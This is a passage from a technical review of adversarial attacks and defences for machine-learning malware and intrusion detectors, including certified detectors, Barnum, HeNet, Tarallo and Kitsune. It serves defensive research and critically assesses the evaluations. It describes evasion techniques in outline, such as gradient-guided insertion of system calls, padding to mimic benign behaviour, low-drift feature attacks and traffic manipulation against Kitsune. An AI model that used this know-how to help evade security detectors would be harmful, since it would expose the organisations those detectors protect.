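Any permitted sequence of changes then leaves the score the same or higher. For example, an attacker who can add sections but not remove them can only raise the number of sections. But the attacker can lower the share of bytes with a particular value by adding other bytes. A monotonic classifier on ordinary EMBER features therefore has no such guarantee. Monotonic boosted trees withstood the attacks on only 73.5% of files, slightly fewer than ordinary trees.

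Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without a program's source code. No attack succeeded against monotonic boosted trees that used these features, but the trees detected malware less accurately. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. The monotonic trees reached 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees on the same features and 97.5% for ordinary trees on EMBER features.

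A random forest without any guarantee offered a better compromise on the 40 features. It reached 94.6% and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of files. Choosing features that are hard to manipulate seems to have provided most of the protection.

The team also built ERDALT, which learns suitable combinations of features from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the original call falls but the combined count of both stays the same, so a monotonic classifier can safely use the combined count. ERDALT reached 93% on the ROC measure and 96% robustness, but its protection depends on the attacks in its training data.

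The monotonic guarantee holds even against an adaptive attacker if the list of available changes is complete. It fails if the attacker can also lower features, for example by hiding imports. The ROC measure averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how much malware these classifiers would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

### A certificate from noisy copies

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's verdict on a particular file. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such proofs with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a file's features and takes a majority vote.

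The system classifies 50 altered copies of each file, using a model trained on similarly altered malware. It divides the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50. For each copy, it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero, then adds normally distributed noise (σ = 0.3) to 10% of the remaining features.

The usual proof assumes that every feature receives noise. The noisy copies of two similar files then overlap heavily, so the classifier must give both files similar shares of votes. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy of the original gets a malicious verdict. For a file at distance *d* from the original, that probability is at least

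Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It stays above one half, and the majority verdict stays the same, as long as *d* is less than the certified radius

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

The system can only estimate *p* from a limited number of votes, so it uses the lower end of the Wilson score interval at 99.9% confidence as a cautious estimate. With 50 copies and σ = 0.3, the formula gives the following results.

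| Malicious votes out of 50 | Lower estimate of *p* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 45 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.39 | None |

With 30 votes, the majority is still malicious, but the lower estimate is below one half, so there is no certificate. Using more copies raises the lower estimate for the same share of malicious votes. If 90% of 100 copies are classified as malicious, the radius is about 0.22 (Giri and colleagues give 0.23), compared with 0.16 for 90% of 50 copies.

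#### What the radius covers

The radius is a straight-line distance in feature space, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the features. A radius of 0.16 covers a change of 0.15 in one feature, or a change of 0.015 in each of 100 features.

Many changes that preserve a file's function are far larger than these radii, so the certificate doesn't cover them. EMBER's raw features include the number of sections and the file's size in bytes, so adding a single section moves a file by at least 1, more than three times the largest radius in the table. Rescaling the features would reduce that distance, but a tool such as GAMMA changes many features at once.

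Giri and colleagues tested smoothing on malware rewritten by PyMetaEngine, which changes a program's instructions while aiming to preserve its behaviour. They claim that the certificate holds whatever changes PyMetaEngine makes, but this would be true only if every rewritten file stayed within the radius. To show that the changes are small, they report that most rewritten files have a cosine similarity above 99% to the originals. However, cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers, not the distance between them. For example, the lists (1000, 0) and (1100, 0) have a similarity of 100% but are 100 apart.

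The proof also doesn't guarantee the verdict here, because this system adds noise to only a few features in each copy. For example, suppose a classifier flags any file in which one feature exceeds 0.5, and a file has a value of 0.51. The feature is zero in 20% of copies, noisy in 8% and unchanged in 72%, so about 76% of copies get a malicious verdict. With enough copies, the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. But lowering the feature by just 0.02 makes all the unchanged copies benign, so most copies then get a benign verdict.

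#### What the experiments tested

The PyMetaEngine attack was too weak to show whether smoothing helps. The unprotected classifier detected 99.80% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed one 99.86%.

Giri and colleagues then added random noise to the features of the rewritten malware. With 40% of the feature groups affected, the unprotected classifier detected 84.14% of the malware and the smoothed one detected 99.60%. The smoothed classifier therefore tolerates the kind of noise used in its training, but none of these tests used changes chosen to mislead it, as an adaptive attacker would.

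Smoothing preserved accuracy on unaltered files. The reported figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.25%, which is low enough to be useful, at least on benign files like those in the test.

### Guarantees based on bytes

Other certified detectors work on a program's bytes, which avoids the problem of measuring distance between features. One approach divides the file into pieces, classifies each piece separately and takes a majority vote.

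If 15 of a file's 20 pieces get a malicious verdict, an attacker who can rewrite any four pieces can at most reduce the vote to 11 against 9, so the overall verdict is guaranteed to stay malicious. This guarantee covers even an adaptive attacker, provided they rewrite no more than four pieces.

The guarantee covers only a limited amount of added content. Ten new pieces classified as benign would tie the vote at 15 each, and an eleventh would reverse it. If each piece holds 32,768 bytes, a size used in this research, reversing the vote takes about 360 kilobytes. GAMMA's average additions in the EMBER experiments were about that large or larger.

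Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, compared 30 Windows detectors, including versions of four neural networks with certified defences. They trained all of them on the same set of about 600,000 files. They measured robustness by how much altered malware each detector still caught as the number of changed bytes increased, and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Original | Voting on fixed-size pieces | Voting on copies with random bytes deleted |
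|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | 0.80 | Not tested | Not tested |
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The certified versions ranked between the two stronger networks and the two weaker ones. None performed nearly as well as the ordinary EMBER trees. These results are consistent with the guarantees, because some attacks added megabytes of data, well beyond the changes the certificates cover.

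The certified detectors also had an easier test. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing time, so Ponte and colleagues used malware altered to evade other detectors. These scores therefore don't measure how well a certified detector would withstand an adaptive attack.

False positives are another practical difficulty. The team set the ordinary detectors' thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1%, but left the certified ones to decide by majority vote because changing the threshold might invalidate the certificate. A company that raises the threshold to reduce false alarms could therefore lose the guarantee.

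Classifying many altered copies is also slow. Judging by the benchmark's speed scores, the versions using random deletion needed about 1.7 to 3 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the original networks and about 0.14 seconds for the EMBER trees.

### Watching for drift

Malware classifiers tend to become less accurate as software changes, a problem known as concept drift. Many companies therefore monitor a classifier's scores for unusual shifts. This monitoring might also detect an attack that turns many high malware scores into low ones.

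Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tested whether an attacker could avoid this. They used a public collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files, and gave the attacker full access to a neural network trained on it. Their attacks altered only the numerical features, not the files themselves, so the same changes might not be possible in working malware.

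The attack changes the malware's features along the classifier's gradient towards a benign verdict, with a limit on how far each feature can move. Some versions add a penalty for moving too far from the original malware. One version measures this distance for each file, and another measures it between the altered files as a group and the originals.

One of the drift measures was the population stability index (PSI). It sorts scores into ranges and adds up

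(*c* − *r*) ln(*c*/*r*)

for each range, where *r* is the share of scores there before the attack and *c* the share afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is a large shift. The limits below are in standard deviations of each feature.

| Penalty | Limit per feature | Malware classified as benign | Average PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.10 |
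| None | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.51 |
| Distance for each file | 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.08 |
| Difference between groups | 0.1 | 58.5% | 0.30 |
| Difference between groups | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.33 |

Attacks that caused little drift also achieved little evasion. The 3.1% includes malware that the classifier missed before any attack, and it was the same at a limit another ten times smaller, so most of it probably comes from those misses. All the attacks with high evasion rates caused large drift. The group penalty helped the attacker somewhat. At a limit of 0.2, the attack with the penalty achieved more evasion with less drift than the attack without it at 0.1.

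This is encouraging for defenders, but the attack was unusually easy to notice because Acharya and Zhang compared a set of malware before and after altering all of it. A company sees mostly benign files and doesn't know in advance which ones are malicious. Suppose a classifier normally flags 200 of 10,000 files a day, and an attack gets 50 of those past it. The share flagged falls from 2% to 1.5%, which gives a PSI of only about 0.0015 if the monitor uses two ranges, flagged and not flagged.

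The attacks were adaptive in that they tried to limit drift, but they penalised changes in the features, while the monitor measured changes in the scores. The study doesn't report how often ordinary changes in software would set off a false alarm. A company could make the monitor sensitive enough to notice 50 missing detections, but normal day-to-day variation might then trigger it constantly.

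## Barnum: detecting intrusions from a processor's record of execution

Barnum is a detector from Georgia Tech and Intel that is also a module of MLsploit. It opens a document in an ordinary program such as Adobe Acrobat Reader, records the path the processor takes through that program's code, and checks whether the path looks normal. Unlike the classifiers that retraining and certificates try to protect, it does not judge a file by its contents.

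### Why it records the reader

A malicious document does harm through the program that opens it, the document reader. *Barnum* (Yagemann, Sultana and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways of doing this. An exploit uses a memory bug to make the reader run instructions in an order its programmers never intended. A document can also abuse the reader's own functions, which requires no bug. For example, a script in a PDF can call a legitimate function that saves an attachment and opens it. The reader shows a warning, but the attack succeeds if the user accepts it.

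Both kinds of attack affect the path the processor takes through the document reader's code, while a new author name or an unused element in the file has little or no effect on it.

An older defence, control-flow integrity, compares each jump in a program with a map of permitted jumps. *Using Deep Learning to Solve Computer Security Challenges* (2019) points out that attackers can design exploits that stay within this map, and attacks that abuse legitimate functions never leave it. Barnum therefore applies a stricter test by checking whether the program's path is usual, not just permitted.

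Documents suit this approach better than programs do. A malicious program can wait for hours and act only after a test has ended. A malicious document has less time, because closing the document reader early stops the attack. Even during an attack, though, the reader spends most of its time on ordinary work such as drawing its window, so the detector has to find a small abnormal part in a long, mostly normal record.

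### From processor trace to verdict

Intel Processor Trace is a hardware feature that records the branches a program takes. For a conditional branch, it stores one bit, 1 if the program took the branch and 0 if not. For an indirect jump or call, whose destination the program works out as it runs, it stores the destination address. Yagemann and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 4%. According to Noirot Ferrand, Burke and colleagues (2025), software that adds monitoring instructions to a program is much slower, and malware can evade it. Their own tracing tool uses other branch-recording features of Intel processors.

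Barnum runs the document reader in a virtual machine and controls the trace from the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Malware inside the virtual machine should therefore be unable to turn off or edit the trace.

The trace is too compressed to use directly because its ones and zeros don't identify the branches they describe. Barnum combines it with a copy of the reader's code, taken from memory just before the document opens, and follows the code from branch to branch to recover the exact instructions that ran. It then divides them into basic blocks, which are straight runs of instructions that end at a branch, and numbers each block, turning the trace into a long list of block numbers.

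This list is missing some code. The document reader turns certain scripts into machine code while it runs, and Barnum records only where the path enters and leaves that code and the operating system's kernel. Barnum also can't reconstruct the path through libraries that the reader loads after the document opens.

Barnum then trains a neural network to predict the next block from the 32 before it. Each group of 32 ends at an indirect jump, an indirect call or a return, because an exploit can divert the program only at those points. In the paper's example, which uses groups of three, the program runs blocks 701, 224 and 612, the last of which ends in an indirect call, and the network should predict block 968. The trace already contains the correct next block, so no labelling is needed, and training needs only benign documents.

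The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence item by item and carries information forward from earlier items. To keep it small, the team sorted the blocks into 1,024 categories and trained it to predict the next block's category. An unexpected block therefore counts as correct if it shares a category with the expected one. The team compared the LSTM with a lookup table that counted which block had followed each sequence in training. At the same accuracy, the table used 2,030 megabytes of memory and the LSTM used 2.7.

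Barnum reduces each document to two averages, the share of correct predictions and the network's confidence in its wrong ones. A confident mistake is more suspicious than a hesitant one, because it means that the reader left a path the network thought it knew well. A straight line separates normal from abnormal combinations of the two averages. In an invented example, a document counts as normal if

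accuracy − 0.5 × confidence when wrong ≥ 0.6

If predictions are 90% accurate for each of two documents, but the wrong predictions have an average confidence of 40% for the first document and 95% for the second, the first scores 0.70 and the second about 0.43. Barnum therefore flags only the second.

The team placed the actual line so that all the benign training documents fell on the normal side. Many lines meet that condition, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose one. If the malicious test files influenced the choice, the reported miss rates are somewhat too low.

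### Results on PDF and Word files

Yagemann and colleagues tested Barnum on Windows 7 with Acrobat Reader 9.3 and Word 2010, training a separate model for each program.

| | PDF | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Benign files for training | 875 | 100 |
| Benign files for testing | 375 | 100 |
| Malicious files for testing | 1,639 | 379 |
| False positives | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious files missed | 39 (2.4%) | 10% |

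The paper's comparison table gives the detection rate for PDFs as 97.8%, which appears to be a slip. The text gives 97.6%, which matches both the miss rate and the count of 1,600 detected out of 1,639.

One malware family, pdfka, accounts for 1,314 of the malicious PDFs, or 80%. All of its traces contain an indirect jump that the network mispredicts and that appears hundreds of times, so they fall far from the boundary. The 39 misses therefore probably came mostly from other families. If all of them did, Barnum missed 12% of the remaining 325 files.

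That would be close to the result for Word, where most of the malware relied on macros, small programs embedded in a document. Only 25 of the malicious Word files had no macros, and Barnum detected all of them. The misses must have been among the other 354, about 11% of which went undetected. The malicious PDFs near the boundary also tended to abuse the PDF reader's functions, while those farther away used exploits. An exploit makes the program follow paths that benign documents rarely or never trigger, whereas a macro uses the same functions as a legitimate document, at most in an unusual order.

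The difference matters because over 97% of document malware relied on macros or similar functions, according to reports from 2016 that Yagemann and colleagues cite. The Word result is therefore probably a better guide to the document malware of that period than the PDF result. Two earlier detectors that used the contents of Office files had lower miss rates, 5.6% and 3.7%, but they were tested on different samples and used features that an attacker can alter more easily.

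#### False alarms

Finding no false positives in 375 files is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.8%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁷⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.8%. At that rate, a company that opens 100,000 PDFs a day would get about 800 false alarms a day. The Word test, with 100 benign files, is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

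The calculation also assumes that future documents resemble those in the test, which is doubtful. The benign PDFs came from a few sources, including conference proceedings and a public collection from 2013. In training, opening them ran only 12% of the instructions in the library that probably contains most of Acrobat Reader's functions. Near the end of training, some new documents still produced traces in which 15% of the block sequences had not occurred before. A harmless document that uses an unfamiliar feature, such as an unusual kind of form, could therefore look abnormal.

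#### Workload

Barnum needed 5.7 hours to analyse 1,783 PDFs on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics processor (GPU), or about 7,500 a day. A service that receives a million files a day would need about 133 of these GPUs, though newer hardware would reduce the number. The traces average 30 megabytes each, so they would fill 30 terabytes a day. If a fast static classifier checked the files first and sent only 1% of them to Barnum, two of the same GPUs would be enough.

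Every program needs its own model. Training the model for the PDF reader took a day and a half, and a new version of the reader would probably need a new model because its code would contain different blocks.

### Malware that had stopped working

The team began with 2,410 PDFs that matched antivirus signatures and had to check by hand which ones still did anything malicious in the test machine. Only 1,639 (68%) did. The rest failed because the exploit worked only in particular versions of the PDF reader, was unreliable and crashed it, or loaded the attack from a server that had since gone offline.

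The team had already chosen old software to give the malware the best chance of working. PlatPal, an earlier detector that runs each PDF on two operating systems and compares the results, had only 320 working samples.

This decay affects tests of dynamic detectors much more than tests of static ones. A malware sample's contents stay the same after it stops working, so a test can still count a static classifier as correct for flagging it. If Yagemann and colleagues had kept the other 771 files, many would have behaved like ordinary documents. Barnum would have labeled them benign, and the test would have counted those correct verdicts as misses.

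Removing them was therefore right, but it also changed the mix of attacks. The remaining files are biased towards self-contained exploits that work reliably in Acrobat Reader 9.3, with too few attacks that depend on a server. The 2.4% miss rate is therefore weak evidence of how well Barnum detects server-dependent attacks. The decay also makes comparisons between detectors less certain. PlatPal flagged 75.9% of its 320 samples and Barnum flagged 97.6% of its own, but the two sets contained different malware.

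Saving traces as well as files would help later researchers. At 30 megabytes each, the traces of all 1,639 malicious PDFs would take up about 49 gigabytes. They would remain usable after the last server had gone offline. However, they would show the behaviour of only one version of the reader.

Another solution is to simulate the attacks. *One for All and All for One* (2024), which presents a detector for small embedded devices, took traces of normal execution and inserted sequences that imitate two kinds of memory attack. This removes the need for working malware, but the detector then faces only the attacks its developers thought to imitate.

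### The Mimicus test

The abstract of *Barnum* calls the detector robust against evasion because it detected 500 adversarially altered PDFs. The team picked these at random from the malicious PDFs and altered them with Mimicus, a library for evading PDF classifiers. Mimicus adds elements near the end of a file and changes metadata such as the author's name. These changes can defeat a classifier that relies on static features, but they do not change the attack's behaviour.

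Since Barnum's features come only from that behaviour, the altered files should produce nearly the same traces as the originals. The test confirms that Barnum doesn't depend on the file's contents. It was not an adaptive attack, because the files were not altered to make the document reader's execution path look normal.

The abstract's wording is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Barnum had missed 39 of the 1,639 original files, so a random sample of 500 should include about 12 of the missed files, and Mimicus added nothing that would help Barnum detect them. The body of the paper claims only that accuracy did not fall, which is more plausible than Barnum detecting all 500.

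Yagemann and colleagues state that Barnum's resistance to Mimicus does not show that evading Barnum is impossible. They argue only that evasion would be harder, because an attacker would have to adjust the exploit without breaking it.

An adaptive test might begin by diluting an exploit's effect on the averages. Under the invented rule above, suppose ordinary activity gives 90% accuracy, with 40% confidence in the wrong predictions, and an exploit adds 1,000 predictions, all wrong, with 95% confidence. If the whole trace contains 10,000 predictions, accuracy is 81%, confidence when wrong is 69%, and the score is about 0.47, so Barnum flags the file. If the trace contains 100,000 predictions, accuracy is 89%, confidence when wrong is 45%, and the score is about 0.67, so the file passes.

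More ordinary activity could therefore hide an attack. Yagemann and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a document can't add harmless activity for long before the user closes the reader. How much harmless activity an attack would need, and whether it has time to add it, depends on the detector's actual decision boundary and the length of the recording. An experiment could measure both. A defender could score short stretches of the trace separately, though every extra score creates another chance of a false alarm.

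### HeNet: execution traces as images

Two members of the Barnum team had already worked on a similar detector at Intel. *HeNet* (Chen, Sultana and Sahita, 2018) also used Processor Trace to monitor Acrobat Reader 9.3, but converted the trace into images.

HeNet converts the recorded branch bits and destination addresses into numbers from 0 to 255, the range of a grey pixel. It cuts the sequence into pieces and arranges each piece as an image of 224 by 224 pixels. An image-recognition network, first trained on ordinary photographs and then retrained on these images, estimates the probability that each piece is malicious. HeNet averages the estimates and flags the document if the average exceeds a threshold, which the team set at 0.5. Because HeNet works directly on the recorded data, it avoids reconstructing every instruction, which is slow.

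HeNet learns from both malicious and benign traces, while Barnum learns only from benign ones. This should help HeNet detect attacks similar to those in its training data, but a new kind of attack may resemble neither class. Barnum can in principle flag any departure from normal behaviour, but it may also flag unusual benign documents.

HeNet correctly classified all 53 documents in its final test, 31 benign and 22 malicious. With so few files, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 9%, and the miss rate as high as about 13%. All the malicious files used exploits, the kind of attack that was also easier to detect with Barnum.

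One of the exploits shows how averaging can weaken a detector, although nobody had designed it to evade HeNet. It called a common text-comparison function in a loop for part of its run. The network classified roughly the last fifth of the trace as benign, which lowered the average probability of an attack to 0.62, not far above the threshold.

Chen, Sultana and Sahita left adversarial tests to future work and named the threshold as a possible weakness. They expected attacks to be difficult because the attacker must change the reader's execution path while keeping the reader working. These "pixels" record branches in running code, so an attacker can't change them freely, just as with a program's bytes.

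### Attacks that change the recorded behaviour

Tests of related detectors have come closer to an adaptive attack. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2014) describes one such detector, which is older than Barnum. It monitored Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader with performance counters, which count processor events such as memory writes or mispredicted branches. The detector learned normal counts for four events at a time, sampled every 512,000 instructions.

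They then assumed that the attacker knew which events the detector counted. The attack code stood out because its counts were unusually low, so they padded it with instructions that raised the counts but had no other effect. This was awkward because most of the added instructions changed several counts at once, and padding inside a loop raised them far too much. Beyond a certain amount, padding made the code look suspicious again.

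The padding lowered the detector's ROC measure by up to 6.5%. The weakness is probably greater than that, because the team padded for only one event at a time, although they expected combinations to work better. They also did not try the attack they considered most powerful, which mixes the malicious code with real code from the target program. They suggested choosing the events at random as a defence. Picking four events from ten and using one of four sampling lengths gives 210 × 4 = 840 possible models, and the attacker wouldn't know which one was running.

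Later researchers made more progress against counter-based detectors. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes attacks that work out how such a detector behaves and then evade it with little slowdown. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) describes a defence similar to random selection. It switches between several detectors and uses game theory to find the best way to switch. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, concluded that counter values themselves don't reliably show whether a program is malicious. This criticism applies less to Barnum, because a full trace preserves the order of events, while a counter keeps only totals.

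#### Recurrent networks and sequences of calls

*Tarallo* is the closest test of Barnum's kind of model. It attacks two detectors that use LSTM layers to classify the sequence of system functions a Windows program calls. Tarallo uses the gradient of a known model to find where in the sequence an extra call would most affect the score, inserts the call that moves the score furthest in the right direction, and repeats.

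Tarallo was tested on recorded call sequences from 2,708 programs that the detector had caught. With added calls limited to 20% of the original number, it evaded detection 97% of the time, while random additions succeeded 27% of the time. Across all successful cases, Tarallo needed an average of 27 extra calls, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

The success rate fell when the team built the altered programs and ran them. Because malware can behave differently from run to run, additions designed for one recording may end up in the wrong place in the next. Tarallo deals with this either by running the malware several times and attacking the longest recording, or by searching for additions that work on all the recordings at once.

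The headline success rate of 99% for programs that were run again is 72 of 73 runs, under the tightest limits on the number and variety of added calls. Under the loosest limits, the two methods succeeded in 57% and 65% of runs. These rates are per run, not per malware sample, and they seem to include only samples for which the search found a solution, so they are not evasion rates in the usual sense.

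Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded a second detector that the attacker had never seen. That detector was a weak target because it missed much of the original malware at its recommended threshold. The team therefore loosened the threshold until the false positive rate was between 10% and 32.5%, far too high for practical use.

These results show that recording behaviour and using a recurrent network alone do not stop an adaptive attacker. They are weaker evidence about Barnum, because a call adds one item to Tarallo's sequence but may add many blocks to Barnum's trace, most of which the attacker didn't choose. An attacker who controls only a document also has less freedom than one who can rewrite a whole program. But Barnum's block predictions also have a gradient, so an attacker could use a similar search to at least estimate which paths would look normal.

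#### Graphs of system activity

Other detectors use the operating system's logs to build a graph of which programs started which others and which files they opened. In a mimicry attack, the attacker surrounds the malicious activity with activity typical of benign programs. *SoK* (October 2026), a review of such detectors, cites a study in which mimicry evaded every graph-based detector tested without changing the effect of the attack.

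Two detectors from 2026 did better against mimicry. *ProvAgent* ran the software released with an earlier attack on one public dataset and reports stable detection. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* reproduced the same attack by adding 1,000 to 5,000 misleading connections to the graph. The detector's overall accuracy measure fell modestly, and the malicious activity remained visible.

Both tests are more demanding than Barnum's test with Mimicus, because mimicry changes the behaviour that the detector analyses. But the mimicry attack predates both detectors and was designed to evade others. ProvAgent learns what each kind of program normally does, so copying benign activity from a different kind of program makes the attack more conspicuous. An attacker who knew this could copy activity from the same kind of program.

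*SoK* also distinguishes mimicry from attacks that delete or falsify the records. Barnum's hypervisor protects strongly against falsified records, since the processor writes the trace and malware in the virtual machine can't reach it. It doesn't protect against mimicry, in which the record is accurate and the recorded behaviour looks normal.

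## Network intrusion detectors: altering traffic without breaking the attack

Mimicry also works against network intrusion detectors. Many learned detectors classify traffic by its sizes, timing and addresses, much of which the attacker controls, and ignore packet contents, which encryption often hides. An attacker has to send packets, but can choose when to send them and can mix in harmless ones so that the traffic looks more like ordinary use.

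### From packets to features

A packet is a small block of data with a header that gives its source, destination and protocol. A flow is the series of packets in one exchange between two computers. Some detectors summarise each flow by its duration, number of packets and packet sizes, and pass these numbers to a classifier. CICFlowMeter is a common program for calculating them. Other detectors update their statistics with every packet.

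Kitsune belongs to the second group. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed it to run on cheap routers with little memory, without an expert to label traffic. It learns what normal traffic looks like on its own network and flags traffic that differs.

For each packet, Kitsune calculates 115 statistics, 23 for each of five periods ranging from the last tenth of a second to the last minute. They describe traffic from the same sender, between the same two computers, and between the same two ports on those computers. They include the average packet size, the variation in size, the number of packets and the time between packets.

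Storing every recent packet would take too much memory, so Kitsune keeps three running totals: a weight *w*, which acts as a count, the sum of the values *LS*, and the sum of their squares *SS*. When a packet arrives *t* seconds after the last one, Kitsune first multiplies all three by 2^(−λ*t*), where λ sets how quickly the contribution of older packets shrinks. It then adds 1 to *w*, the new value to *LS* and its square to *SS*. The mean is *LS*/*w*, and the standard deviation is √(*SS*/*w* − (*LS*/*w*)²).

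Suppose λ is 1 and a packet of 100 bytes arrives, followed one second later by a packet of 400 bytes. The old totals halve, so *w* becomes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and *LS* becomes 50 + 400 = 450. The mean size is 300 bytes and the standard deviation is 141. If the second packet arrives after three seconds instead, the mean is 367 and the standard deviation is 94. By changing only the timing, the attacker has also changed two features that describe packet size.

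### Reconstruction error as the alarm

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower middle layer. If it has seen only normal traffic, it reproduces normal traffic well and unusual traffic badly. The reconstruction error measures the difference:

error = √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² / *n*)

*x* is the list of *n* features and *y* is the network's reproduction of it. For example, if the scaled features are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the network returns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the error is 0.06. If an attack produces the features 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 and the network returns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the error is 0.34.

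Kitsune uses many small autoencoders because they run faster than one large one. It sorts the 115 statistics into groups whose members tend to rise and fall together, and gives each group its own autoencoder. A final autoencoder takes their reconstruction errors as input. It has learned which errors normally occur together, and its own reconstruction error is the packet's score. Kitsune raises an alarm when the score reaches φβ, where φ is the highest score during training and β is a sensitivity setting of at least 1.

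Mirsky and colleagues recorded eight attacks on a network of surveillance cameras and one on a wireless network of household devices, where they infected a camera with the Mirai botnet malware. Kitsune trained on the first million packets of each recording and scored the rest. It outperformed the two other detectors that process packets one at a time, and on some attacks it beat methods that had access to the whole recording. Kitsune could process about 5,400 packets a second on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

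One of the main tests set the false positive rate at 0.1% of packets. Eight cameras like those in the study send roughly 2,300 packets a second, so that rate would produce about two false alarms a second unless the software combined them. A million packets covered only 8 to 52 minutes, a short time to learn what is normal.

The study did not test altered attacks. However, Mirsky and colleagues warned that Kitsune treats all traffic as benign during training, so an attacker already on the network might escape detection later. If the attacker arranged this on purpose, it would be a poisoning attack.

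### What an attacker can change

The attacker controls only the packets they send. They can delay a packet, but a long delay may break the connection, and a flood meant to overwhelm a server has to stay fast. Deleting or reordering packets may break the attack. Some of Kitsune's statistics also depend on the victim's replies, which the attacker can influence only indirectly.

Attackers have more freedom when adding packets, because they can send ones that the victim's computer discards but the detector still counts. These packets must carry the same addresses as the real attack traffic to affect the same statistics, and they must not provoke replies or interrupt the connection.

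Padding is harder to use in an attack because the victim's computer won't undo it. Amoeba, a tool for getting past internet censorship, can pad and split packets because a cooperating computer at the other end puts them back together.

A test that changes a flow's features but ignores its packets can go wrong. In an invented example, a flow has four packets of 100, 100, 100 and 500 bytes, sent one second apart, so its mean packet size is 200 bytes. A feature-space attack shows that the classifier would accept the flow if the mean were 350 bytes.

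| Feature | Original flow | Feature-space change | One 950-byte packet added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total bytes | 800 | 800 | 1,750 |
| Mean size in bytes | 200 | 350 | 350 |
| Largest packet in bytes | 500 | 500 | 950 |
| Duration | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Mean gap | 1 s | 1 s | 0.75 s |

No traffic can match the third column, because four packets totaling 800 bytes always average 200 bytes. Adding a 950-byte packet partway through produces the desired mean of 350 bytes, but it also changes four other features, and the classifier may reject the result.

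Simple rules catch some impossible flows. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the features of attack flows towards the average benign flow, and notes that doing this naively can produce negative byte counts or fractions of a packet. Its attack corrects these values, but the paper acknowledges that the corrected flow may still be impossible to send.

### Replayable traffic against Kitsune

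Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) built an attack that changes the traffic itself, described in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. Others later used the attack as a benchmark under the name of its software, Traffic Manipulator.

The attacker collects benign traffic from a network they control and trains two neural networks on it, without ever querying the target detector. One network proposes feature vectors close to those of the attack, and the other, a surrogate for the detector, tries to distinguish them from benign ones. The resulting vectors look benign and stay close to the original attack, but they may not correspond to any real traffic.

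A second search then looks for real traffic as close as possible to those targets. It starts with several altered versions of the attack, each with its own delays and added packets. At every step, each version moves towards its own best result so far and the best result in the whole group. The search could add up to half as many packets as the original attack contained and make the attack last up to five times as long.

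Han and colleagues tested six attacks on Kitsune. Mirai, fuzzing (sending random commands to find bugs) and the SSDP flood came from Kitsune's own recordings. The port scan, password guessing and distributed flood came from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of attacks staged on a test network. The table gives evasion rates for an attacker who knows exactly which features Kitsune uses and for one who has to guess them from common practice.

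| Attack | Knows all features | Knows no features |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 99% | 83% |
| Fuzzing | 99% | 83% |
| SSDP flood | 79% | 53% |
| Port scan | 98% | 36% |
| Password guessing | 72% | 50% |
| Distributed flood | 56% | 33% |

The denominator of these rates is the traffic that Kitsune originally detected, as in the usual definition, but it is measured in packets instead of whole attacks. If 99% of an attack's packets evade detection, the other 1% may still raise an alarm. A company that investigates every alert might catch the attack, while one that waits for many alerts from the same computer might not.

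A drop in anomaly score is a poor substitute for an evasion rate. For the distributed flood, the alterations lowered the average score by more than 99.99%, yet 44% of the packets still triggered an alarm because the original scores were many orders of magnitude above the threshold.

Kitsune was unusually easy to evade with the Mirai traffic, with an evasion rate of 99%. When Han and colleagues gave Kitsune's features to other learning methods, the rate fell to between 34% and 60%. It fell to 39% when they kept Kitsune's autoencoders but used features from CICFlowMeter, so the choice of features mattered about as much as the choice of model.

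The attack also beat an earlier white-box attack on Mirai, 99% to 95%. A white-box attacker could have used the same method and more, so the result is stronger evidence that the earlier search was weak than that inside knowledge has little value.

#### Whether the attacks still worked

Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered traffic on test networks. For Mirai, they checked whether the scan still found the same eight vulnerable devices, how many scans it made and how long it took. The final effect stayed the same for all six attacks. This is stronger evidence than most of the malware studies offer, since many of them relied on the design of their changes to keep the malware working.

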